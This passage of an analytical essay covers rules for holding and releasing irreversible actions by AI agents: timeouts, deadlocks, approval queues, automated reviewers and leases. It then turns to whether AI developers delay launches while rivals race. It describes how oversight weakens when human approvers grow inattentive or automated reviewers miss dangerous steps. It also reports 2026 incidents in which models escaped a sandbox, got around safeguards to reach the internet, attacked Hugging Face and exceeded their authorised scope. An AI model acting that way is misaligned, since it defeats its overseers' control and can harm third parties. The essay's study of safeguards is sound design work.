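The window can also mislead agents about what others have done. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that a deletion on Railway had failed. It had succeeded, but the volume remained visible during the 48-hour window, so the user kept repeating the request. An agent that counts replicas could make a more serious mistake. If replica 1 still appears in the list while it awaits deletion, B may count two replicas and delete replica 2. The list should mark replica 1 as pending deletion, and any check at commit should leave it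 out of the count.

An undo window cannot reverse a message that someone has already read or a payment that the recipient need not return. These effects have to be held before delivery, as in Cordon's outbox. An email service, for example, can let users cancel a message for thirty seconds only because it waits that long to send it. An undo window also does not restore lost time. Thirty hours after the PocketOS deletion, Crane was still working to restore service to his customers.

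## Releasing held actions and testing the arrangement

A hold prevents a coordination failure only if the rule for releasing it is sound. Under a poor rule, an irreversible action may go ahead just because nobody answered in time, or agents may wait for one another indefinitely. Either can happen even when the hold itself works as the operator intended.

### When time runs out

A hold normally ends when the information it was waiting for arrives, such as confirmation that a copy is complete. The release rule also needs a default in case nothing arrives. The simplest defaults are to carry out the action or to cancel it.

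Suppose no answer has come, and let q be the probability that the action is sound. A sound action brings a gain G and prevents damage H that would otherwise occur, while an unsound one causes a loss L. Going ahead is better than cancelling if

q > L/(G + H + L).

For the order that an agent cannot cancel, G is 10, L is 20 and H is 0, so the software should place the order only if it is at least 67 per cent likely to be sound. If a missed order would also stop a factory, at a cost of 90, the threshold falls to 17 per cent.

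| Action | Default when time runs out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data or publishing a document | Cancel | The agent can ask again, but nobody can undo a mistake |
| Revoking a leaked password | Act | Delay does damage, and someone can restore access later |
| Moving to a system that needs four agents out of five | Cancel for every agent | Moving only the agents that are ready would cause a shortfall |
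| Closing a security hole with a change nobody can undo | Ask a person before the deadline | Either default can do irreversible harm |

The value of q depends on why no answer came. In the earlier example, the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a bad order each minute, so 17 minutes without an alarm raise the probability that the order is sound from 80 to 96 per cent. If the monitor has crashed, the probability is still 80 per cent. A rule that treats silence as evidence that an order is sound should therefore require the monitor to confirm regularly that it is running.

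### Pausing, deferring, escalating and rolling back

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), a "reasoning plane" decides whether each step of an agent's work may proceed. Four other planes enforce the decision on the network, on identities and permissions, on the machines the agent uses, and on data. Of the reasoning plane's six interventions, two narrow the agent's permissions or modify its request, and the other four stop, delay or reverse the work.

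| Intervention | How it normally ends | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A stated condition becomes true | The agent's work resumes |
| Defer | A stated condition becomes true | The software decides afresh, often by pausing or escalating |
| Escalate | A person or a more authorised agent answers | The design sets no time limit |
| Roll back | The software has restored an earlier saved state | Not applicable |

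Tallam's "defer" is a hold, not a deferral option, because the software imposes it.

The interventions can follow one another. Suppose an agent asks to delete a table of customer records. The software defers the request until a second agent confirms that it has copied the table, and sets a deadline of two o'clock. No confirmation arrives by then, so the software escalates the request to a person, who narrows the first agent's permission to the rows that the second has already copied. If the deletion later turns out to be a mistake, the software rolls it back from the copy.

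When a deferral reaches its deadline, the software may replace it with a pause, and when the pause reaches its own time limit, the work resumes. The deletion could then commit even though nobody confirmed the copy. Tallam makes the time limit on a pause optional, so an operator can leave it out for irreversible actions. Any such sequence should end by cancelling the action or waiting for a person.

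Rollback cannot replace a good release rule, because it needs a compensating step for everything the agent has done. Tallam requires the policy to explicitly authorise any action that cannot be compensated for. Rolling back one agent is also difficult when other agents have built on its work. Tallam proposes detecting such conflicts but does not specify how. The tests covered only the decision-making core, which took a few microseconds per decision, and not a full system with live agents.

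### Waiting in a circle

A deadlock can involve more than two agents. Suppose agent A will delete some old records once B has copied them. B can't copy them until C enlarges the disk, and C is waiting for A to finish with the database. Each rule is sensible, but none of the agents can ever proceed.

Software can detect this by keeping a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. A circle of arrows is a deadlock. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents in video games. One language model writes a plan for the whole team, in which an agent can wait for a teammate to start or finish a step, or for a condition in the game. Before the software adds an arrow from A to B, it follows the existing arrows from B. If they lead back to A, the new arrow would close a circle, so the software prompts the language model for a new plan. The search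 is quick because each agent usually waits for only one other.

The search finds only circles of agents waiting for other agents. If B's plan contains "wait until the disk has 100 gigabytes free" instead of "wait for C", the software records no arrow from B to C and misses the deadlock. An operator can fix this by recording which agent can make each condition true. The search also misses an agent that has crashed or never finishes, because no circle exists. An agent waiting for either of two others needs a different test, because it is not stuck as long as one of them can proceed.

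Independent agents have no central planner that can break a deadlock by changing everyone's plan, so the software has to cancel one agent's request. This is safe if that agent has taken no irreversible action yet, so agents should obtain everything they need before their first irreversible step. The software should choose a request that takes little work to restart and avoid cancelling the same agent's request every time, or that agent may never finish.

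### Checking again before the commit

Information that justified an action at the start of a hold may be wrong by the end. In the replica example, a person might approve a shutdown forty minutes after the agent requests it. If the other replica has failed in the meantime, the shutdown will delete the last copy unless the software recounts the replicas when it releases the action.

When several holds end together, releasing the actions one at a time, with a new check before each, prevents conflicts between them. For example, an approval service that has been down for an hour may clear dozens of requests at once when it returns. Each request may have been safe when an agent made it, but two of them may now conflict.

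A permission can also expire while an action is on hold. In Tallam's design, every delegated permission expires, and no agent can pass one on for longer than its own lasts. If a permission lasts 24 hours and the hold lasts 48, the software should refuse the action at release or ask for a new permission.

An approval should cover only the action that the reviewer saw. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation for its Codex coding agent, a user who overrules a refusal authorises one retry of that exact action, and the retry still goes through review. Users can also approve a type of action for a whole session. If a user did this for shutdowns, approving the first shutdown would also release the second, whatever had happened to the replicas in between.

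Restoring an agent after a failure can preserve an approval even though the facts it was based on have changed. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. If the recovery software restores the old files but keeps the scan record, the agent may publish the infected version as verified. Wu and colleagues also caused a duplicate payment by using a rollback in LangGraph. A rollback returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world, so an operator should keep the list of payments made and approvals used where a rollback can't change it.

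Agents can check a plan often without changing it often. SyncPlan includes a small model that estimates whether events have made the current plan invalid. In tests where You and colleagues disrupted the cooking game Overcooked, for example by making a player drop an item, the fully trained system succeeded in 94.1 per cent of runs with this model and 82.3 per cent without it. The percentages and error margins match 16 and 14 successes in 17 runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Replanning at fixed short intervals reduced success to 23.5 per cent, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. This drop, according to You and colleagues, occurred because unnecessary new plans disrupted work in progress.

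### Timeouts that hide a success

If an agent sends a payment request and receives no reply, the payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded but the reply was lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it may pay twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy in a simulated office system. For some agents, when a call failed, the software checked whether the action had already taken effect and repeated it only if it had not. Other agents repeated failed calls without checking. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The simulator lost replies, showed changes late, carried out some actions only partly and introduced conflicting changes.

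At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72 to 20 per cent in the customer task and from 76 to 20 per cent in the invoice task. Duplicates fell in all six combinations of task and fault level, although two of the reductions narrowly missed statistical significance, with only 25 runs per method. The comparison somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because the researchers told the other agents to retry without checking, which a capable agent might not do unless told to.

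The check still fails when a change takes time to appear. An agent that looks too early sees no payment and sends another. Mansoor and colleagues allow the check to return "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", and the software then waits and looks again. In a separate trial, agents that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for agents that checked and then retried if necessary. The agents that never retried also completed slightly more tasks. If the result of a check on an irreversible action remains unknown, the safest response is to ask a person.

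Another safeguard is a unique key, like those in Cordon, that the receiving service uses to detect repeated requests. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the approximate time. If two agents try to pay the same invoice, their keys differ and both payments go through. The key also changes if the software recalculates it after a long hold, so the service no longer recognises the request. The key should identify the invoice instead of the agent, and the software should calculate it only once, when the request enters the hold.

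An agent may mistake a hold for a failure. If it gets no reply for ten minutes, it may send its request again, and a reviewer may then approve both. The software should reply at once that it has received the request and is holding it. When Codex's reviewer times out, OpenAI reports this separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

### Human approval as a queue

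If agents produce 60 holds an hour and a person needs five minutes to review each, the holds require 300 minutes of review per hour. Five reviewers can supply exactly that if they never pause. But when holds arrive at random times, reviewers are sometimes idle and cannot recover that time during busy periods, so the queue tends to grow without limit.

One or two extra reviewers can greatly shorten the wait. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives an average wait before review of about three minutes with six reviewers and about 50 seconds with seven. But AI agents may send requests in bursts. If all 60 requests arrive together and each review takes exactly five minutes, the last request waits 45 minutes for one of six reviewers.

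When a queue is overloaded, many holds reach their time limit and the default applies. Suppose 80 holds arrive each hour and five reviewers can handle 60. In the long run, 20 holds an hour, a quarter of the total, will expire without review, however long the time limit is. If the default is to act, these irreversible actions go ahead unchecked. If it is to cancel, the agents may resubmit the requests and lengthen the queue.

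Reducing the number of approval requests helps more than hurrying the reviewers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of these within a sandbox, a restricted environment in which they need no approval. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval, which at five minutes each is 60 hours of work. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, so the human work fell to 15 minutes.

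The automated reviewer missed about 10 per cent of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by taking an irreversible step that nobody had asked for. It also judges one agent's request at a time, so, like Cordon, it could approve both shutdowns in the replica example. Any reviewer, human or automated, needs to see the other pending requests for the same system.

### What near-automatic approval is worth

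Figures that Anthropic published in 2026 suggest that people approve nearly everything agents ask for. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August, gives a figure of 97 per cent.

A careful reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

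Anthropic used these results to support its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, so people may be more careful with their own projects. The automated reviewer also did worse in Anthropic's earlier test, where it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

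The order example shows how such approval rates affect the value of a hold. Suppose one order in five is bad, waiting reduces the payoff by 10 per cent, and the reviewer approves every sound order.

| Reviewer | Bad orders stopped | Value of the order |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | – | 4.00 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 3.60 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.78 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 4.09 |
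| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 6.80 |

A hold is worth its delay only if the reviewer stops at least 11 per cent of bad orders. The average tester barely reaches this level, and with a tired one the hold does more harm than good. When bad orders are rarer, the reviewer has to stop a larger share of them to justify the same delay.

The hold may also give the operator false confidence, because some users skip it and others remove much of its protection through their settings. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 48 per cent of active command-line users had a rule that approved either every shell command or a class of commands broad enough to allow practically the same thing.

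People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents. Many of these rejections may concern style or approach rather than safety, so the figure does not show that people find dangerous steps in plans. Still, it suggests that an operator should ask reviewers to approve a few complete plans, each showing the irreversible steps and what other agents are doing, instead of many single commands. The operator could check whether reviewers are still reading by occasionally planting a request that the software never carries out.

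### Agents that never let go

An agent can block others without a deadlock. It may crash while holding a lock, keep renewing a claim to a file, or never answer when others ask whether it objects. In a group with conflicting interests, an agent may block others deliberately.

The usual protection is a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. But suppose A's lease expires while its model is still running, and B takes over and shuts down replica 2. If A then shuts down replica 1, both copies are lost. To prevent this, the software can number each lease higher than the last and refuse any action that carries an old number.

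Renewals also need a limit, or an agent could hold a lease forever. A limit for each agent is not enough. If nine agents may each delay an action for ten minutes, they can block it for 90 minutes by objecting one after another, but for only ten if they all have to object within the same ten minutes. An operator should therefore also limit the total time others can hold any one action.

When that limit expires, the software needs a rule for missing answers. If silence counts as refusal, one unresponsive agent can block any action, but if it counts as consent, an agent that wants the action can force it through by delaying everyone else's objections. Requiring two other agents to confirm the action avoids both problems, as long as two agents respond and judge it independently.

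Developers also stop agents whose requests are repeatedly refused. OpenAI interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Anthropic stops Claude Code after three refusals in a row or 20 in total and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. If the stopped agent holds a lock that other agents need, the software has to free the lock and withdraw the agent's pending requests, or stopping the agent will leave the others waiting.

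### A test plan

An operator can test the whole arrangement by running the same tasks under three conditions:

- With *no hold*, every tool call takes effect immediately.
- With an *imposed hold*, the software delays each irreversible action for a set time and checks again before the commit.
- With a *free choice*, each agent has a deferral option.

As in the proposed experiment on the message format, the imposed hold should last as long as agents wait on average when they have the choice.

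The tasks should cover all four forms of coordination failure. They could include a migration that needs four of five agents and a confidential draft that any agent can publish. The test should also include lost replies, delayed updates, crashed agents and reviewers who never answer. The operator should use the same random seeds for these faults in every condition, as Mansoor and colleagues did, so that no condition has easier faults.

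| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Joint success | Share of runs in which the group reaches its goal without irreversible damage |
| Collisions | Share of runs with at least one collision |
| Needless holds | Share of held actions that would have been safe if carried out at once |
| Waiting time | Total minutes lost by all agents, with the longest single wait shown separately |
| Deadlocks | Share of runs with at least one deadlock, with other stalls counted separately |

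To identify needless holds, the operator can copy the environment when a hold begins and carry out the action immediately in the copy. The operator should count duplicate actions separately, because agents may reach their goal and still pay a bill twice.

The number of runs depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose that collisions occur in 4 per cent of runs without a hold, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 2 per cent. With a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size, each condition needs about

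(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98)/(0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 runs,

or 3,420 in total. If the operator compares all three pairs of conditions and tightens the significance level to allow for this, the number rises to about 1,520 each. A trial with 25 runs per condition would typically produce only one collision without a hold, and could not detect the improvement.

Tests on tasks with more frequent conflicts need far fewer runs. Detecting a fall in the conflict rate from 40 to 20 per cent takes about 80 runs per condition. But such tasks make holds look more useful than they are in ordinary work, where most holds may be needless. An operator can use difficult tasks to find faults in the release rules, then measure waiting time and needless holds on a sample of normal work.

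Before the test, the operator should decide how much waiting is acceptable to prevent one collision. If the limit is 500 minutes of agents' time, a hold that reduces collisions from 4 to 2 per cent of runs is worthwhile only if it adds no more than ten minutes of waiting per run on average.

Deadlocks may be too rare for the test to find. If 1,140 runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A system that carries out 1,000 such tasks a day could then have two or three deadlocks a day, so it needs the graph search and the time limits even if the test finds no deadlocks.

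## Delaying the launch of an AI model when rivals may not wait

An operator can make its own agents wait, but nobody can make competing AI developers wait unless a government takes on that power. Otherwise, each developer can defer its launch, but it has to decide without knowing whether its rivals will wait too.

### Which steps a developer can take back

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall them, because anyone may have made a copy. If it keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access, it can end that access later. Even then, it can't undo a cyberattack already carried out with the model, and rivals keep whatever they learned from using it.

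An AI model can also cause harm before it is launched. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were being tested for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the delays developers announced that year therefore affected training rather than launches.

| Step | Can the developer undo it? | What a delay beforehand can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | Yes, by deleting it, unless somebody has stolen the weights | Whether security is good enough to protect the weights |
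| Use the model to build its successor | Only by discarding the successor as well | Whether the model has faults that the successor could inherit |
| Offer hosted access | It can end the access, but can't undo what users have done | Whether the safeguards against misuse work |
| Publish the weights | No | How people misuse the hosted version |

Delaying a launch, like delaying any irreversible action, is worthwhile only if the developer learns something or uses the time to make the model safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies this test to the whole industry. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about these risks. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of research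 could greatly reduce the danger.

But delaying a launch helps developers find problems only if someone looks for them. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack.

### How a rival shortens the wait

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models a winner-takes-all patent race between two firms, each of which can start research by paying a set-up cost it cannot recover. The patent's value fluctuates, so a firm without rivals would wait until that value was well above break-even.

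Weeds gives two numerical examples that differ only in how much the patent's value fluctuates. The next table shows the patent values at which the firms invest in each example. By her equations, a firm without rivals would break even at a patent value of 3.25 in both.

| Who invests | Volatility of 15% a year | Volatility of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A firm without rivals | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| The first of two racing firms | 3.48 | 4.11 |
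| The second of two racing firms | 5.25 | 6.48 |
| Two firms that wait for the best joint date | 6.80, but each would break ranks | 10.6 |

At the lower volatility, the fear of losing the patent removes most of the value of waiting. A lone firm would wait until the value was 60 per cent above break-even, while the first of two rivals invests when it is 7 per cent above.

At the higher volatility, the two firms can wait even longer than a lone firm would. Each knows that if it invests, the other may follow at once, and the resulting race would cost both firms money they could have saved. The first firm to invest therefore sets the start of the race, and both do better if it starts late. With Weeds's other numbers unchanged, this joint wait becomes possible at a volatility of about 21 per cent. The value at which the first firm invests can then jump from about 3.7 to 8.1.

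Even then, the firms won't necessarily both wait, because racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that expects its rival to start early should start early too. Weeds assumes that the firms settle on the outcome that is better for both, and that each can respond immediately when the other starts. The second assumption is doubtful for AI developers, who can see a rival's launch but usually not the start of its training. A developer that can train in secret for months has less reason to fear an immediate response. Weeds expects racing to be more extreme when there are more firms, with almost no delay beyond the break-even point.

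Her model also leaves out harm to anyone except the two firms. It shows when fear of a rival destroys the commercial value of waiting, but a developer that could harm the public has reasons to wait that aren't reflected in the patent's value.

### When uncertainty brings the first move forward

A second launch can help the first developer as well as take customers from it, for example if more businesses learn to use such models. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, add this possibility. Their firms earn a fluctuating income from an irreversible investment. Let δ_L be the proportional change in the first firm's income when the second invests, and 1 + δ_F the second firm's income as a share of what a lone firm would earn. When uncertainty is low, an increase in it makes the first firm invest sooner if

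βδ_L > 1 + δ_F,

where β is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows.

The first firm invests when leading becomes as attractive as following, because if it waited until leading was better, its rival would move first. More uncertainty makes following more valuable, because the follower can wait to see how conditions turn out. It also makes leading more valuable, because the follower invests only if conditions turn out well, and the leader then benefits from its arrival. If uncertainty raises the value of leading more than the value of following, the first firm invests sooner.

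Suppose the second firm's arrival raises the first firm's income by 40 per cent, and the second firm earns half of what a lone firm would. With interest at 5 per cent and no expected growth, doubling the volatility from 10 to 20 per cent makes the first firm invest slightly sooner, when income reaches 97 rather than 98 per cent of the break-even level. The second firm invests much later, when income reaches 3.7 rather than 2.7 times that level.

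Mason and Weeds find that greater uncertainty can also have a potentially larger effect by switching firms from waiting together to racing, or from racing to investing together at an earlier date. In Weeds's own example, greater uncertainty made a longer joint wait possible. Because the effect can go either way, a developer can't assume that uncertainty about the market will make its rivals more patient.

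### What rivals know about one another

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. More teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. Less obviously, the danger in the model also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

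In a small example of how this can happen, two teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, and each chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus s finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. Each team cares only about finishing first with a safe AI.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 0% |
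| Its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability cannot tell whether cutting precautions would win the race or only make its AI dangerous, and with these numbers it takes every precaution. When both capabilities are known, the weaker team takes no precautions, and the stronger team can take them only up to the size of its lead and still win. If it leads by 0.3, its AI is safe only 30 per cent of the time.

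This result need not conflict with Weeds's joint wait, which depends on firms being able to observe each other, because the two models concern different information. Developers need to know whether a rival has started in order to wait together, while precise knowledge of how close the rival is can encourage both to take risks. An outside evaluator could in principle report the first without the second, but in practice the two often come together. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in autumn 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate helps the public judge the risk, but also gives rivals a reason to hurry.

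### The delays of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The stronger team in the example behaves similarly, since its lead limits how cautious it can be.

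OpenAI's delays followed failures of its own systems. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It delayed training again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet without authorisation. OpenAI also shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September.

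Anthropic announced its own training delay on 30 November. It moved the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January at the earliest. It said no incident had prompted the decision. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable.

| Decision | One-sided or conditional? | What could rivals observe? | Did a rival wait in response? |
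|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Conditional on a significant lead | The policy, but not how Anthropic would judge its lead | None reported |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | One-sided | OpenAI's announcement | Others seemed to slow down at about the same time, without an agreement |
| Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators, September | One-sided | The commitment and the evaluators' reports | OpenAI made the same commitment, which did not involve waiting |
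| OpenAI's training pause, September | One-sided | OpenAI's announcement | None reported, though Anthropic later delayed its own training |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | One-sided | The missing launch | None reported, and Anthropic launched new models in November |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced in November | One-sided | Only what Anthropic disclosed | None reported by early December |

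The August slowdown came closest to a joint wait. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares it to motor racing under a caution flag, but notes that the developers had no formal agreement. Their similar timing is weak evidence that they were responding to each other's restraint, because all of them had learned of the same attack. Amodei argues that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, which a developer could do without considering whether its rivals were waiting.

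*We Must Pace the Frontier* drew the clearest response. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI promised the same. Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival developers, all agreed with the essay within hours. A developer gives up little by agreeing compared with postponing a model. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which concern oversight more than timing.

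Anthropic's November delay was the hardest for rivals to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or can check when training begins. Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but a rival could not have relied on such late and incomplete information when deciding whether to wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

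The delay was also partial. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The competitive harm from these delays is uncertain. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause really hurt its competitive position. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the harm. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei has also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Both companies have an interest in describing their restraint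 as a sacrifice.

### Ways to make waiting conditional

A joint delay can fail because too few developers wait. The simplest remedy is for each developer to promise to wait if all the others do. If a developer has five rivals, and each is independently 80 per cent likely to wait, the chance that all five wait is only 33 per cent. If the promise takes effect when at least four of the five wait, the chance rises to 74 per cent. But this allows one developer to continue alone, and if being first is valuable enough, every developer will want to be the one that continues.

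*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which evaluations for dangerous capabilities trigger a pause. The first relies on voluntary action and public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on the conditions for pausing. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom pause if any model fails. This works somewhat like a batch auction, since no developer loses its place relative to the others when they all wait. The fourth legally requires testing and pausing.

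| Mechanism | Who decides when the wait ends? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to wait if others wait | Each developer | One refusal can free everyone else |
| Shared threshold | The developers, by a test they chose in advance | They may interpret the test differently |
| Common auditor | The auditor | It depends on the access that developers grant |
| Law | A regulator | It may not bind developers in other countries |

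Antitrust law is an obstacle to any agreement between competitors to delay, because a joint promise to develop more slowly can resemble a cartel's promise to produce less, whatever its purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the same worry inside the companies. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This promise doesn't require an agreement with rivals, but to act on it OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and sufficiently careful.

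Outside evaluators could let developers verify a delay without trusting each other. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its commitments, examine its training as well as its finished models, and report incidents. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that evaluators have not received the full access promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators cannot rule out a secret training run unless they can see all of a company's runs.

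OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared threshold the day Anthropic announced its delay. According to Yicai, the limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Release would depend on evidence instead of time, but somebody independent would still have to judge the evidence.

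Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours legislation that combines several of these mechanisms. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait, and could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching safeguards. A fixed wait is easier to enforce, but the capability rule is the more important protection because the wait ends by default even if nobody has learned anything.

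Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. The company calls the wait an experiment, but the gap also fits the idea that a developer can accept a longer delay when its rivals must wait too.

### Whether to delay alone

The case for delaying alone is strongest when each developer's model adds its own risk. Suppose that two developers' models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that delaying a model would halve its risk. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent if neither developer waits, 14.5 per cent if one waits and 9.75 per cent if both do. A developer that waits alone therefore achieves about half the risk reduction that both would achieve by waiting.

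The case is weaker if the first developer to reach some level of capability determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose that the leader's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster now and 5 per cent after a delay, but that a less careful rival would bring a risk of 20 per cent. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes during the delay, waiting reduces the total risk when

5(1 − q) + 20q < 10,

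which means that q must be below one in three. This is the serious form of the objection that a careful developer should not let a careless one win. It justifies refusing a delay only when the delay is likely to change who wins.

Supporters of delaying alone also expect other companies to follow. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Such pressure may spread practices that rivals can adopt easily, such as giving evaluators access. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress, and none of the delays in 2026 clearly did so.

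According to Fudan University's account of a proposal for a joint pause, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so leading laboratories in several countries should stop together, with effective verification. Anthropic makes a related argument about China, saying that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it.

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks American developers can slow down, because they usually lead Chinese developers, though rarely by more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. Thezvi thinks the United States has room for a longer delay, and asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer matters because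 such an agreement would remove the fear of rivals as a reason to continue, but not Amodei's other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

The size of the lead matters in all of these arguments. A developer three months ahead can take six weeks to improve its safeguards and probably still be first, but one only a month ahead probably can't. Each delay also shortens the lead, so a developer that repeatedly waits alone may have too little lead left for another delay by the time its models are dangerous enough to need one.
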